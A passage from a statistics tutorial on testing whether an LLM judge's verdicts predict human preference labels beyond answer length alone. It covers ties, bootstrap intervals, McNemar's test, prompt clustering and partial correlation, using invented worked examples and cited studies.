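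The natural code for a tied verdict is v = 0, halfway between the other two. The joint model then predicts from length alone, using the coefficient b, which may be wrong for ties. For the leaning judge, b was negative because it corrected for the judge's preference, and a tied verdict contains no such preference to correct. The simplest fix is to use the length-only baseline's prediction for every tied pair, so that ties add nothing to the gain. If there are many ties, the analyst can instead fit a separate length coefficient for them in the training folds.

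If both predictors must choose an answer, neither can be right about pairs labelled as ties. One option is to leave those pairs out for both predictors, but this loses some evidence about the judge. For example, *PRIMEAPE* separately reports how often judges favour the longer response when human annotators declared a tie and the judge did not. Another option is an ordered logistic model, which treats a tie as a middle category. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses this form to model human and language-model judgments together, with extra features for how they differ. It predicts the language model's judgment from a latent human preference, which is the opposite direction from the joint model, but the same treatment of ties suits both.

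Invalid outputs need more care than ties because they may depend on length. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the model Kev-4B could not score 27 items in a test of long-context judging because it accepts at most 65,536 tokens. The main comparison counted these items as wrong, and a second used only the 216 items the model could score. The choice matters even more for d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, which have smaller context limits. They scored about 46% overall but 73.8% and 70.4%, respectively, on the items they answered.

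When a verdict is missing in a value-over-length probe, the joint model still has to make a prediction, and the obvious substitute is the baseline's prediction. Counting the missing verdict as an error makes sense when measuring how well a judge performs in actual use. Dropping the items would change the mix of lengths if missing verdicts are concentrated among long answers, which could change the baseline's accuracy. If the analyst drops them, both predictors must be scored on the same remaining items. *PRIMEAPE* keeps only comparisons with valid verdicts in both orders for its length-bias figures. In either case, the analyst should report the share of missing verdicts alongside the gain.

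For a judge that grades one answer at a time, v is the difference between the two scores, and its size can matter as much as its sign. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used logistic regression to estimate how often participants chose the conversation that a language model had scored higher for empathy. Each additional point of score difference raised the odds of agreement by about 15%, and by about 11% when participants made a direct forced choice. A pairwise judge can also provide a v that varies in size if the analyst can see the probabilities it assigns to its possible verdicts.

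The even-handed judge from the earlier table shows how much the extra detail could help. It picked the shorter answer 42 times and was right in 21, so switching to its choice gained nothing. Suppose it also reported high confidence in 20 of those verdicts, and 14 of the 20 were right. The joint model could switch only in those 20 pairs, gaining 14 correct answers and losing 6. Its accuracy would rise from 70% to 78%, even though the judge's choices would be the same.

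When the judge grades single answers and the label is also a grade, such as a human rating, accuracy doesn't apply. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on activation probes, shows that conditional probing for a continuous target reduces to a difference in R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. Here, the gain over length is the held-out R² from length and the judge's score together minus the held-out R² from length alone.

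The same paper divides the gain by the headroom, the difference between what the baseline achieves and what the full input could achieve. The same calculation works for accuracy. If length alone gives 96% accuracy, a judge can add at most four points, so a three-point gain would be three quarters of the headroom. In example A, the gain of 7.5 points is about a fifth of the 35 points between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The true ceiling may be lower, because some labels are noise that can't be predicted from the answers.

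### Constructed example B: information without a gain

A second invented judge, given the same 1,000 pairs, almost always picks the longer answer. It does so in 620 of the 650 pairs where the longer answer is better and in 322 of the other 350.

| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 620 | 30 | 650 |
| Shorter answer is better | 322 | 28 | 350 |
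| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 648 times. When it picks the shorter answer, it is right in 28 of 58 pairs, slightly less than half, so the joint model does better to keep picking the longer one. The joint model therefore scores 0.650, the same as length alone, and the gain is zero. On held-out data the estimated gain could fall slightly below zero, because the judge is wrong in only two more of these 58 pairs than it is right. In some training folds it will be right more often than wrong, and the model will learn to follow it.

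Yet the verdict does contain information. The longer answer is better in 65% of all pairs, but in only 52% (30 of 58) of the pairs where the judge picks the shorter one. If verdict and label were unrelated, we would expect about 20 of those 58 picks to be correct, but 28 are. A chi-square test of the table gives a statistic of about 4.8 and a p-value of about 0.03. The size of the length difference could still explain this association, but which answer is longer can't, because the table already describes every pair in terms of its longer and shorter answer.

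The drop from 65% to 52% doesn't change the joint model's choice, because 52% is still above half. Accuracy therefore doesn't reflect this information, but several other measures do.

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. A predictor can lower its log loss by being less confident where it is more often wrong, even if its choices stay the same. In example B, the joint model lowers log loss from 0.647 to 0.645. This improvement is tiny, but it is larger than the average reduction of about 0.0005 that a useless extra input would produce when the model is scored on the data used to fit it. Held-out log loss doesn't give the larger model this advantage, so it is the better figure to report.

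When the answers in each pair are randomly ordered, AUROC is how often a pair that answer A won gets a higher predicted probability for A than a pair that answer B won, with equal predictions counting as half. It rises from 0.650 to 0.658 in example B because the joint model moves the doubtful pairs toward the middle of the ranking. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, so a predictor that gives 52% when it should give 60% can still rank every pair correctly.

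The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would produce. The analyst fits both models to all the data, takes twice the difference in their log-likelihoods, and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, for the one extra coefficient. In example B the statistic is 4.6, with a p-value of about 0.03. The test assumes independent items, so its p-values would be far too small on a set like MT-Bench, where thousands of votes concern 80 questions. It also assumes that the length term has the right form. If the effect of length reverses for very long answers and the model has only a straight-line term, a verdict that tracks the reversal will look informative.

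Conditional mutual information is the quantity behind all of these. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the verdict when the lengths are already known:

I(label; verdict | length) = H(label | length) − H(label | length, verdict)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information is zero only if verdict and label are independent once length is known. In practice, the analyst estimates it with a chosen type of predictor. *Conditional probing* shows that the difference in log loss between its two classifiers estimates how much of the information that type of predictor can use. A logistic model with a linear length term may therefore give a lower or higher estimate than a flexible model.

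| | Length only | Joint model, example A | Joint model, example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.734 | 0.658 |
| Log loss | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.645 |
| Conditional information, in bits | 0 | 0.087 | 0.003 |

On every measure, example A's verdicts clearly add information beyond length alone. Example B's verdicts carry about one twenty-sixth as much information as example A's, and reporting only "p = 0.03" would hide how little that is.

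### Which measure to report

Medical statisticians have argued over this choice for years, because evaluating a new blood marker raises the same problem as evaluating a judge. Doctors already know a patient's age and blood pressure and want to know what the marker adds. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, noted that researchers often tested both a marker's regression coefficient and the rise in AUROC, and got conflicting answers. In one heart disease study, the marker interleukin 6 was a significant predictor (p = 0.03), but the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant.

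Vickers and colleagues compared the two tests in simulations with 500 patients. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive in about 5% of runs, as intended, and the standard test for a difference in AUROC in less than 1%. Because the AUROC test was so conservative, it also missed useful markers more often. In one setting, the likelihood-ratio test detected a useful marker in 90.5% of runs and the AUROC test in 35.9%.

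Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, objected that these simulations misused the AUROC test, so the poor results did not show a defect in AUROC itself. Vickers and colleagues had suspected part of the cause, which was that they ran the test on predictions for the same patients used to fit the models. This inflates both AUROC values together. The objection seems right about AUROC as a measure, but it doesn't justify the common practice of applying the test to two fitted models when one contains the other. A value-over-length probe compares two such models, which is a reason to use held-out predictions and to treat a rise in AUROC as a description of the effect.

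*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the apparent paradox that a statistically significant marker may barely raise AUROC, especially if AUROC is already high without it. Likewise, a judge's verdict may be statistically significant but barely raise AUROC on pairs where length alone is nearly perfect.

Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, puts the likelihood first, since a marker that can't improve it is unlikely to affect treatment, but adds that a better fit may be too small, or confined to too few patients, to change a decision. For judges, this suggests matching the measure to the use. For someone who will take the judge's choice in each pair, accuracy is the relevant measure, and the judge in example B is no use. Someone who wants to send doubtful pairs to human annotators could use it a little,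 since its 58 short picks mark pairs where length is a poor guide. Log loss or AUROC would show this small benefit. Choosing the measure before seeing the results prevents the analyst from searching for one that favours the judge.

### Why the comparison is with length

Comparing the joint model with the judge alone, instead of with the length-only baseline, measures how much length adds to the verdict. For the coin-flip judge, the joint model scores 70% and the judge alone scores 50%. The 20-point difference is entirely due to length, so it isn't evidence that the verdict carries any information about the answers.

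Mukherjee and Sitaram trained an activation probe on 49 judges and applied it to a fiftieth, using none of that judge's labels. The probe agreed with the human labels about 8 percentage points more often than the judge's own verdicts did on adversarial LLMBar, but about 3 points less often on RewardBench 2. When the researchers combined the activations with answer length, the predictions agreed with the human labels more often than the verdicts did on both benchmarks, by 32 points on LLMBar and 27 on RewardBench 2.

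The larger gains appear to bring the combination only to about the accuracy of length alone, or below it. The judges averaged 48.3% on LLMBar before order averaging and 45.6% after it. Adding 32 points to either gives between 78% and 81%, and the length-only classifier scores 80%. On RewardBench 2 the same calculation gives between 89% and 96%, against 96% for length. These are sums of averages, not a paired comparison, but they suggest little or no gain over length on either benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the combined figure mostly to length, keep it in an appendix, and use only the internals-only result to support their claims about activations.

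The combined reader uses activations where a value-over-length probe would use the verdict, but the same comparison with length applies.

### Shuffling verdicts among pairs of similar length

A judge's length bias should not count toward its gain, and a shuffling test checks whether it does. The analyst records each verdict as "picked the longer" or "picked the shorter", groups pairs with similar length ratios, and shuffles the verdicts at random within each group. Shuffling preserves how often the judge picked the longer answer in each group, but removes any link between a verdict and the content of its pair. The analyst then refits the joint model, recomputes the gain, and repeats the process many times, starting from a new shuffle each time.

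The p-value is the share of these arrangements, counting the real one, that give a gain at least as large as the real gain. Log loss or a simple count can replace accuracy, which helps when the accuracy gain is zero, since a gain of zero can never be significant in this test. In example B, with all pairs in one group, the count of correct short picks averages about 20 after shuffling and reaches the real count of 28 in only about 2% of shuffles.

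Shuffling the verdicts leaves the length-only baseline intact, so it tests only what the judge adds to that baseline. Shuffling the labels would be easier, but it also removes their connection with length, so it tests whether the predictors find anything at all. Mukherjee and Sitaram use shuffled labels to check their activation probes, which then fall to about 50%.

Statisticians call the procedure a local permutation test. If length enters only as a few distinct categories, such as longer and shorter, shuffling within each category is valid without further assumptions about how length affects the labels, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Actual length ratios are nearly continuous, so hardly any two pairs share the same one. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that when exact matches are this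 rare, no test can be valid for every possible pattern in the data and also have useful power. The analyst therefore has to assume that verdicts and labels change gradually with length, so that pairs in the same group are nearly interchangeable.

Groups that are too wide break this assumption. The earlier judge chose the longer answer unless it was more than twice as long as the other, so it seemed to add ten points while using only length. If all 200 pairs are in one group, shuffling moves its "shorter" verdicts onto pairs where the longer answer usually wins. The ten points disappear, so they wrongly appear to come from information beyond length. If the pairs are divided at a ratio of two, every verdict within a group is the same, so shuffling changes nothing. The ten points remain in every shuffle, which shows that they are an effect of length that the baseline missed.

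Narrow groups also reduce the test's power, because shuffling a few verdicts leaves little to compare. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) report in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that Kim and colleagues use roughly n^(2/5) groups, or about 16 for 1,000 pairs. The paper shows that groups can be much smaller, even two neighbours from the sorted list, with at most a constant loss of power when the data change smoothly. That loss can still matter when the judge is weak. In example B, if the size of the length difference had no further effect, only about 27 of the 500 two-pair groups would contain both kinds of verdict and both kinds of label. About 17 of those would favour the judge and 10 would go against it, a split that chance produces fairly often. With the same verdicts, the single large group gave a p-value of about 0.02.

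## Putting a paired bootstrap interval on the gain

In example A, the joint model was right 7.5 percentage points more often than length alone on 1,000 pairs. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would have given a different gain, perhaps 6 or 9 points. The bootstrap estimates how much the gain varies between samples by drawing many new samples from the original 1,000 pairs.

### The procedure

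1. For each of the n held-out pairs, record whether the length-only baseline was right and whether the joint model was right. Score the pair +1 if only the joint model was right, −1 if only the baseline was right, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong.
2. Draw n pairs at random with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all. Each drawn pair keeps its score.
3. Average the scores of the drawn pairs. This is the gain in that resample.
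4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the gains and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. With 10,000 resamples, these are roughly the 250th and 9,750th values.

This is the percentile bootstrap. It takes little compute because the judge and both models have already made their predictions. Many studies use 1,000 resamples. In example A, the ends of the interval would shift by about 0.1 points between runs with 1,000 resamples and about 0.04 points with 10,000. Using 10,000 is worthwhile when one end is close to zero.

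### What pairing buys

In example A, 140 pairs score +1, 65 score −1 and the other 795 score 0. With a sample this large, a normal approximation gives almost the same interval as the bootstrap and shows where its width comes from:

variance of the scores = disagreement rate − gain² = 0.205 − 0.075² = 0.199

standard error = √(0.199 / 1,000) = 0.0141

The interval is 7.5 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 4.7 to 10.3 points.

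If the analyst ignores the pairing and treats the two accuracies, 72.5% and 65.0%, as coming from separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the variances of the two results add up to 0.427, and the interval widens to between 3.5 and 11.5 points. That calculation allows for one predictor getting an easier set of pairs than the other, which can't happen when both predict the same ones. Matching the paired interval's precision this way would take about 2.1 times as many pairs.

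Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a similar amount on real data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard. In every comparison, a paired test needed fewer questions than the usual unpaired formula gives, by a median factor of 2.15.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test also depends only on the pairs where the two predictors disagree. If neither were better, each would be right in about half of those pairs. The exact version calculates the probability that fair coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The large-sample version squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total. In example A, this gives (140 − 65)² / 205 = 27.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about two in ten million.

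The test gives a p-value, while the bootstrap gives a range for the size of the gain. They usually agree on whether the gain could plausibly be zero, but in borderline cases the answer can depend on the method. Kotawala describes two models whose accuracy on 10,042 commonsense questions differed by 0.46 points. The large-sample test gave p = 0.049, the exact test gave p = 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval included zero. Choosing the method in advance prevents the analyst from picking the one with the most favourable result.

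Mukherjee and Sitaram trained an activation probe on a 24-billion-parameter judge and ran a paired comparison of its predictions with the judge's own verdicts on 590 held-out items. The activation probe matched the human labels 4.9 points more often than the judge did, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3 points and an exact McNemar p-value of 0.005. These figures imply that the activation probe and the judge disagreed on roughly 100 items, and that the activation probe was right on about 65 of them. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would widen the interval to about −0.2 to 10.0 points, which includes zero. Neither predictor was a length-only baseline, so the result does not measure a gain over length.

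### Resampling whole prompts

The basic procedure assumes the pairs are independent, but benchmarks often contain several pairs from the same prompt. If a judge can answer a question correctly, its verdicts will probably help on every pair from that question. Four such pairs are then weaker evidence than four pairs from different questions, and an interval computed as if they were independent will be too narrow.

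The remedy is to draw prompts instead of pairs, and to include all of a prompt's pairs each time that prompt is drawn. If prompts have different numbers of pairs, resamples will vary in size, so the analyst divides the total score by the number of pairs in that resample.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used this method to test whether a judge can pick the best of several answers to a prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 once each prompt's average was removed. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over a random choice. The interval, from 1,000 resamples of whole prompts, was 18.9% to 23.3%.

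In that data, 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts, so the 20,000 answers were far from independent. For a value-over-length probe, what matters is how strongly the +1, 0 and −1 scores correlate within a prompt. If each prompt has m pairs and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the variance of the gain grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 1,000 pairs in example A came from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and ρ was 0.3, the variance would be 1.9 times as large and the interval would widen from 4.7–10.3 points to 3.7–11.3. The effect would be larger for MT-Bench, where even with ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 or so votes on 80 questions would be equivalent to only about 650 independent votes.

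The right unit to resample may be larger than a single item even when no two items share a prompt. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to software tools. One user query can lead to several such values, so they resampled queries rather than individual values. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Treating the 14 subject areas as clusters raised that number to six.

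### Generalising to other judges

Resampling prompts shows how one judge's gain might vary on new prompts, but not what other judges would gain. A claim about judges in general requires resampling the judges, keeping related judges together.

Mukherjee and Sitaram resampled their 50 judges both individually and by model family. The judges came from 21 families, and six were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Models that share an architecture and training data are likely to make similar errors. Across eight benchmarks, activation probes beat the judges' raw verdicts by an average of 11.7 points, with an interval of 10.5 to 12.9 from resampling individual judges. Resampling whole families lowered the estimate to 10.8 points and widened the interval to 8.9 to 12.7. The estimate probably fell because each family counted once, however many judges it contained.

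These intervals apply to other judges on the same benchmark items. To generalise to new prompts as well, the analyst can draw both families and prompts in every resample.

### Frozen and refitted models

So far, each pair's score has been fixed before resampling. The interval therefore describes how two particular fitted models compare on new pairs. It leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the models, which matters if the joint model could easily have learned a different rule.

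In example B, the fitted joint model ignores the judge's 58 short picks and makes the same choices as the baseline. Every pair therefore scores 0, every resample gives a gain of 0, and the interval has no width. This interval is correct for these two models, but it suggests far too much certainty about the judge. If two more of the 58 picks had been right, the fitted joint model would have followed them.

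If the analyst refits both models in each resample and scores them on that same resample, the gain in example B can never be negative. The joint model follows the short picks when most of them are right in the resample, and otherwise ignores them. It follows them in about 37% of resamples, and the interval runs from 0 to about 1.3 points. The average gain across resamples is 0.2 points, although the gain in the original data was zero.

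This bias is larger when length is a poor predictor. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, neither length nor the verdict is related to the label, and the judge picks the longer answer half the time. A baseline fitted and scored on the same pairs will average about 54.0% accuracy, because it picks whichever direction happens to match more labels. The joint model can choose a direction separately for each kind of verdict, so it will average about 55.6%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points that is entirely noise.

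The solution is to keep fitting and scoring separate within each resample. There are two common ways to do it.

With cross-fitting, the analyst repeats the whole cross-validation inside every resample. Copies of the same pair must share a fold, just as pairs from the same prompt do. With five folds and two models, 2,000 resamples require 20,000 small regressions, which an ordinary computer can handle. The analyst doesn't have to run the judge again.

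With out-of-bag scoring, the analyst fits both models to the drawn pairs and scores them on the rest, a little over a third of the data. This tends to understate the gain because the models learn from fewer distinct pairs, and a resample with an unusually large share of the judge's correct picks leaves fewer of them for scoring. In example B, the average out-of-bag gain is about −0.4 points. The scores also vary more because the test sets are smaller, so their percentiles are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the full-sample gain.

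Refitting makes almost no difference in example A, because the judge's short picks are right often enough for the joint model to follow them in nearly every resample. A frozen interval is adequate when the models make the same choices however the training data are split. Otherwise, the analyst should use cross-fitting.

### When the sample is small

On a small test, a percentile bootstrap interval can exclude zero even when an exact test does not reject zero gain. Suppose a test has 50 pairs, and the joint model and the baseline disagree on four of them, with the joint model right every time. The gain is 8 points, and the bootstrap interval runs from 2 to 16 points. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.125, because four fair coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

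The bootstrap understates the uncertainty here because it can only draw pairs already in the sample. No pair scores −1, so no resample can have a negative gain. The lower end of the interval is above zero because more than 97.5% of resamples include at least one of the four favourable pairs.

The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary pair in favour of each predictor. If the joint model alone is right b times and the baseline alone is right c times, let p = (b + 1) / (n + 2) and q = (c + 1) / (n + 2). The interval is:

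p − q ± 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / (n + 2))

For the 50 pairs, this gives an interval of −1.3 to 16.7 points, which includes zero. In example A, the interval is still 4.7 to 10.3 points, because adding two imaginary pairs to 1,000 barely changes the result.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared such methods on simulated data and on samples from real benchmarks. The main measure was coverage, the share of a method's 95% intervals that contain the true value. For paired differences between right-or-wrong results, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Coverage for the Bonett–Price interval never fell below 90%, while another method, which gave narrower intervals, fell to 80% in its worst case. Arawjo therefore advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For right-or-wrong results, he recommends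 the Bonett–Price interval together with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. In the 50-pair example, the mid-p value is 0.0625.

In one of the study's demonstrations, a small model sorted 120 support tickets using eight different prompts. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets and compared every pair of prompts. The percentile bootstrap's intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time. The BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew, did worse, at 82%.

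*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem for a single accuracy figure: the percentile bootstrap becomes erratic when the true accuracy is 90% or 95%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gave acceptable coverage at every accuracy and sample size tested. BCa did better than the percentile method in those tests but worse than it on the support tickets, so results for single accuracies don't necessarily carry over to paired differences.

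A large benchmark doesn't remove the problem if the two predictors disagree on only a few pairs. If they disagree on four of 1,000 pairs and all four favour the joint model, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval above zero, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.125. Analysts should report the number of disagreements and how they split. The Bonett–Price interval and McNemar's test both assume independent items, so neither can replace resampling prompts when each prompt has several pairs. A test with only a few prompts may have no reliable interval, however many pairs each prompt has.

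### When the interval includes zero

An interval from −2 to 6 points is compatible with no gain and with a gain of 5 points, so it doesn't show that the judge adds nothing.

A pooled result near zero can also hide a clear effect in part of the data. Ma and colleagues measured how much less often judges accept correct values when those values don't appear in the visible dialogue. On one benchmark, the judge Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 4.4. But for one type of value, defaults specified by the software tool, the gap was 14.4 points, with an interval from 4.7 to 22.1.

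To conclude that a judge adds little beyond length, the analyst needs to decide in advance on an equivalence margin, the smallest gain that would matter. Suppose the judge would be worth using only if it added at least 3 points. If the upper end of a 90% interval is below 3 points, the data support concluding that the gain is too small to matter. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test uses only the upper end, and a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on that side.

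| 90% interval for the gain, in points | Conclusion with a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to 2.0 | Any gain is too small to matter |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| −2.0 to 6.0 | Inconclusive |
| 4.0 to 9.0 | There is a gain large enough to matter |

The analyst has to set the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has seen an upper end of 3.8 points can always decide that 4 points is negligible. The margin also applies only to accuracy, so an upper end below it doesn't rule out the kind of information found in example B.

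A narrow interval doesn't protect against systematic error either. In a simulation by Arawjo, a new prompt improved a system's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge favored longer answers. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval from about −1.2 to 1.0. The interval missed the true improvement because the judge's bias almost cancelled it. Adding more items without human ratings would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value. When Arawjo used human ratings of 15 random items per condition to estimate and correct the judge's errors, the estimated improvement was 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.3.

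### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on the gain the analyst wants to detect and on how often the two predictors disagree. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, Kotawala gives a formula that becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (disagreement rate − gain²) / gain²

For a gain of 3 points and a disagreement rate of 10%, this is 7.85 × 0.0991 / 0.0009, or about 860 pairs. The predictors would disagree on about 86 of them, and the joint model would be right on about 56 of those.

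| Disagreement rate | Pairs needed for a 1-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 1,740 | 620 |

The smallest figure is only a rough guide, because a test with 150 pairs would have just seven or eight disagreements. All these figures assume independent pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, the number of pairs needed grows by the same factor as the variance.

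Showing that a gain is negligible also takes a large sample. If the true gain is zero and the predictors disagree on 10% of pairs, the analyst needs about 690 pairs for an 80% chance that the upper end of the 90% interval falls below 3 points. For a threshold of 1 point, the analyst would need about 6,200 pairs.

Small gains are harder to detect on benchmarks where length predicts almost nothing. On JudgeBench, the length-only baseline is little better than a guess, so a joint model that follows the judge will disagree with the baseline on about half the pairs. With 350 pairs, the test can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. That many pairs is enough for a judge such as o3-mini, whose accuracy was almost 29 points higher than the length-only classifier's, but far too few for the average open-weight judge, which was only 2.5 points ahead.

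Standard calculators can give the wrong sample size for a paired comparison. In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% requires 1,028 shared items. A common shortcut multiplies the sample size for two separate groups by one minus the correlation between the predictors' results. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, this gave 515, about half the correct number. Calculating the sample size directly from the variance of the paired differences avoids the error.

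Having the judge compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, may help more than adding pairs. When Landesberg derived preferences from GPT-5's separate scores for 7,000 pairs, 59.8% were ties. When the same model compared the answers directly, ties fell to 3.9%, and agreement with the reference labels, counting each tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. In a value-over-length probe that uses the baseline's prediction for ties, most of the verdicts derived from separate scores could not have contributed to the gain.

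### Testing many judges at once

Suppose an analyst tests 50 judges that add nothing beyond length. If each 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above zero, about one judge will appear to show a gain, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so each judge must pass at the 0.1% level. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but it raises the sample needed to detect the 3-point gain above from about 860 pairs to about 1,880. When missing a useful judge would be worse than including a few useless ones, the analyst can instead limit the expected share of false positives among the judges reported as showing a gain. Mukherjee and Sitaram applied this kind of correction across their eight benchmarks, and the advantage of activation probes remained significant on all of them.

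Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the judges' results are correlated, as they usually are on the same items. The bootstrap can account for this correlation. In each resample, the analyst draws one set of prompts, recalculates every judge's gain on it, and records the largest deviation of any judge's gain from its original estimate, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations replaces 1.96 when calculating the intervals. The Romano–Wolf procedure extends this method by setting aside the judges that pass and testing the rest against a less strict threshold. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for correcting p-values across many tests, but only with at least 30 items.

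Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix an unreliable interval. Arawjo widened the intervals to allow for all 28 possible comparisons among eight prompts. With 20 tickets, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals still missed the true difference about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price intervals. But the Bonett–Price intervals had very low power at that sample size, ruling out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%.

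Comparing two judges requires an interval on the difference between their gains. If one judge's interval is above zero and the other's includes zero, their gains may still be practically the same. Both gains use the same baseline, so the analyst can directly bootstrap the difference in accuracy between the two joint models. If a judge has the largest gain out of 50, chance probably inflated that gain somewhat, so the analyst should estimate it again on new pairs.

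## Other ways to hold length fixed

A value-over-length probe first predicts the label from length alone, then measures how much adding the judge's verdict improves the prediction. Published studies usually control for length in other ways. Some remove its influence with a regression, and others use only pairs where length can't help predict the label. These methods measure different things than the probe does, so a judge can do well on one of them and still show no gain over length in the probe.

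### Partial correlation

When a judge and human raters both grade single answers, researchers often report the correlation between the two sets of grades. Some of that correlation may exist only because both grades rise with length. Partial correlation removes this part. The analyst fits one straight line that predicts the judge's grades from length and another that predicts the human grades from length, then correlates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted grades.

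The calculation needs only three ordinary correlations. With j for the judge's score, y for the label and x for length:

partial r = (r_jy − r_jx × r_yx) / √((1 − r_jx²)(1 − r_yx²))

Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with the labels and 0.60 with length, and the labels correlate at 0.50 with length. The partial correlation between scores and labels, holding length fixed, has a numerator of 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.20 and a denominator of √(0.64 × 0.75) ≈ 0.69, so it is about 0.29.

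For graded labels, the gain over length is the increase in R² from adding the judge's score, and the same three correlations determine it when the relationships are linear. Length alone explains 25% of the variance in the labels, and length and the judge's score together explain 31.25%, so the gain is 6.25 percentage points. Squaring the partial correlation gives 8.3% because it expresses the gain as a share of the 75% that length leaves unexplained. The gain itself is the square of the semipartial correlation, which removes length from the judge's scores but not from the labels and is 0.25 here.

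*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports partial correlations for two small judges that run on local hardware. An instruction-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people and both judges graded all 300 answers from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Raw correlation with human ratings (95% interval) | Controlled for length | Raw minus controlled (95% interval) |
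|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.265 | +0.010 (−0.003 to 0.031) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) | 0.364 | −0.024 (−0.051 to −0.006) |

Answer length explained little of the variation in the human ratings, since its correlation with them was only 0.159. Controlling for length raised Qwen2.5-7B's correlation with the human ratings, because that judge's scores fell slightly as answers got longer (a correlation of −0.108) while the human ratings rose.

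The published correlations imply that length alone explains 2.5% of the variance, and that adding the model's scores raises R² by about 6.8 percentage points for LLaMA-3-8B and 12.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's scores explain 11.6% of the variance on their own, which is less than they add once length is known. These figures come from the same data used to fit the regressions, so held-out gains would probably be a little lower.

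The intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap resamples and cover the raw correlation and the change, but not the controlled correlation. The bootstrap drew answers one at a time even though three answers share each question, so the intervals may be too narrow. The answers were also short, with a median of 77 characters and a maximum of 365. A judge unaffected by length in this range could still favour a 1,000-word answer over a 500-word one because it is longer.

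The main weakness of partial correlation is that it removes only the linear effect of length. Suppose a third of the answers are short, a third are medium and a third are long, with equal differences in length between the groups. The raters and the judge all give 80 to the medium answers and 50 to the rest. Neither set of grades correlates with length, so the partial correlation is 1, even though length determines every grade. A length-only baseline with three bins would predict the raters' grades exactly, so the judge would add nothing. The analyst can fix this by using the same bins to calculate the residuals.

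Partial correlation and the gain can also lead to different conclusions when the label is a choice between two answers and the gain is measured in accuracy. In example B, the gain was zero, but the partial correlation is 0.07 if we code the label, the verdict and the longer answer as +1 for A and −1 for B.

### Matched pairs

Another approach is to keep only pairs whose answers are about equally long and measure the judge's accuracy on those. If length can't separate the answers, a length-only baseline should score about 50%, and any accuracy above that must come from something other than length.

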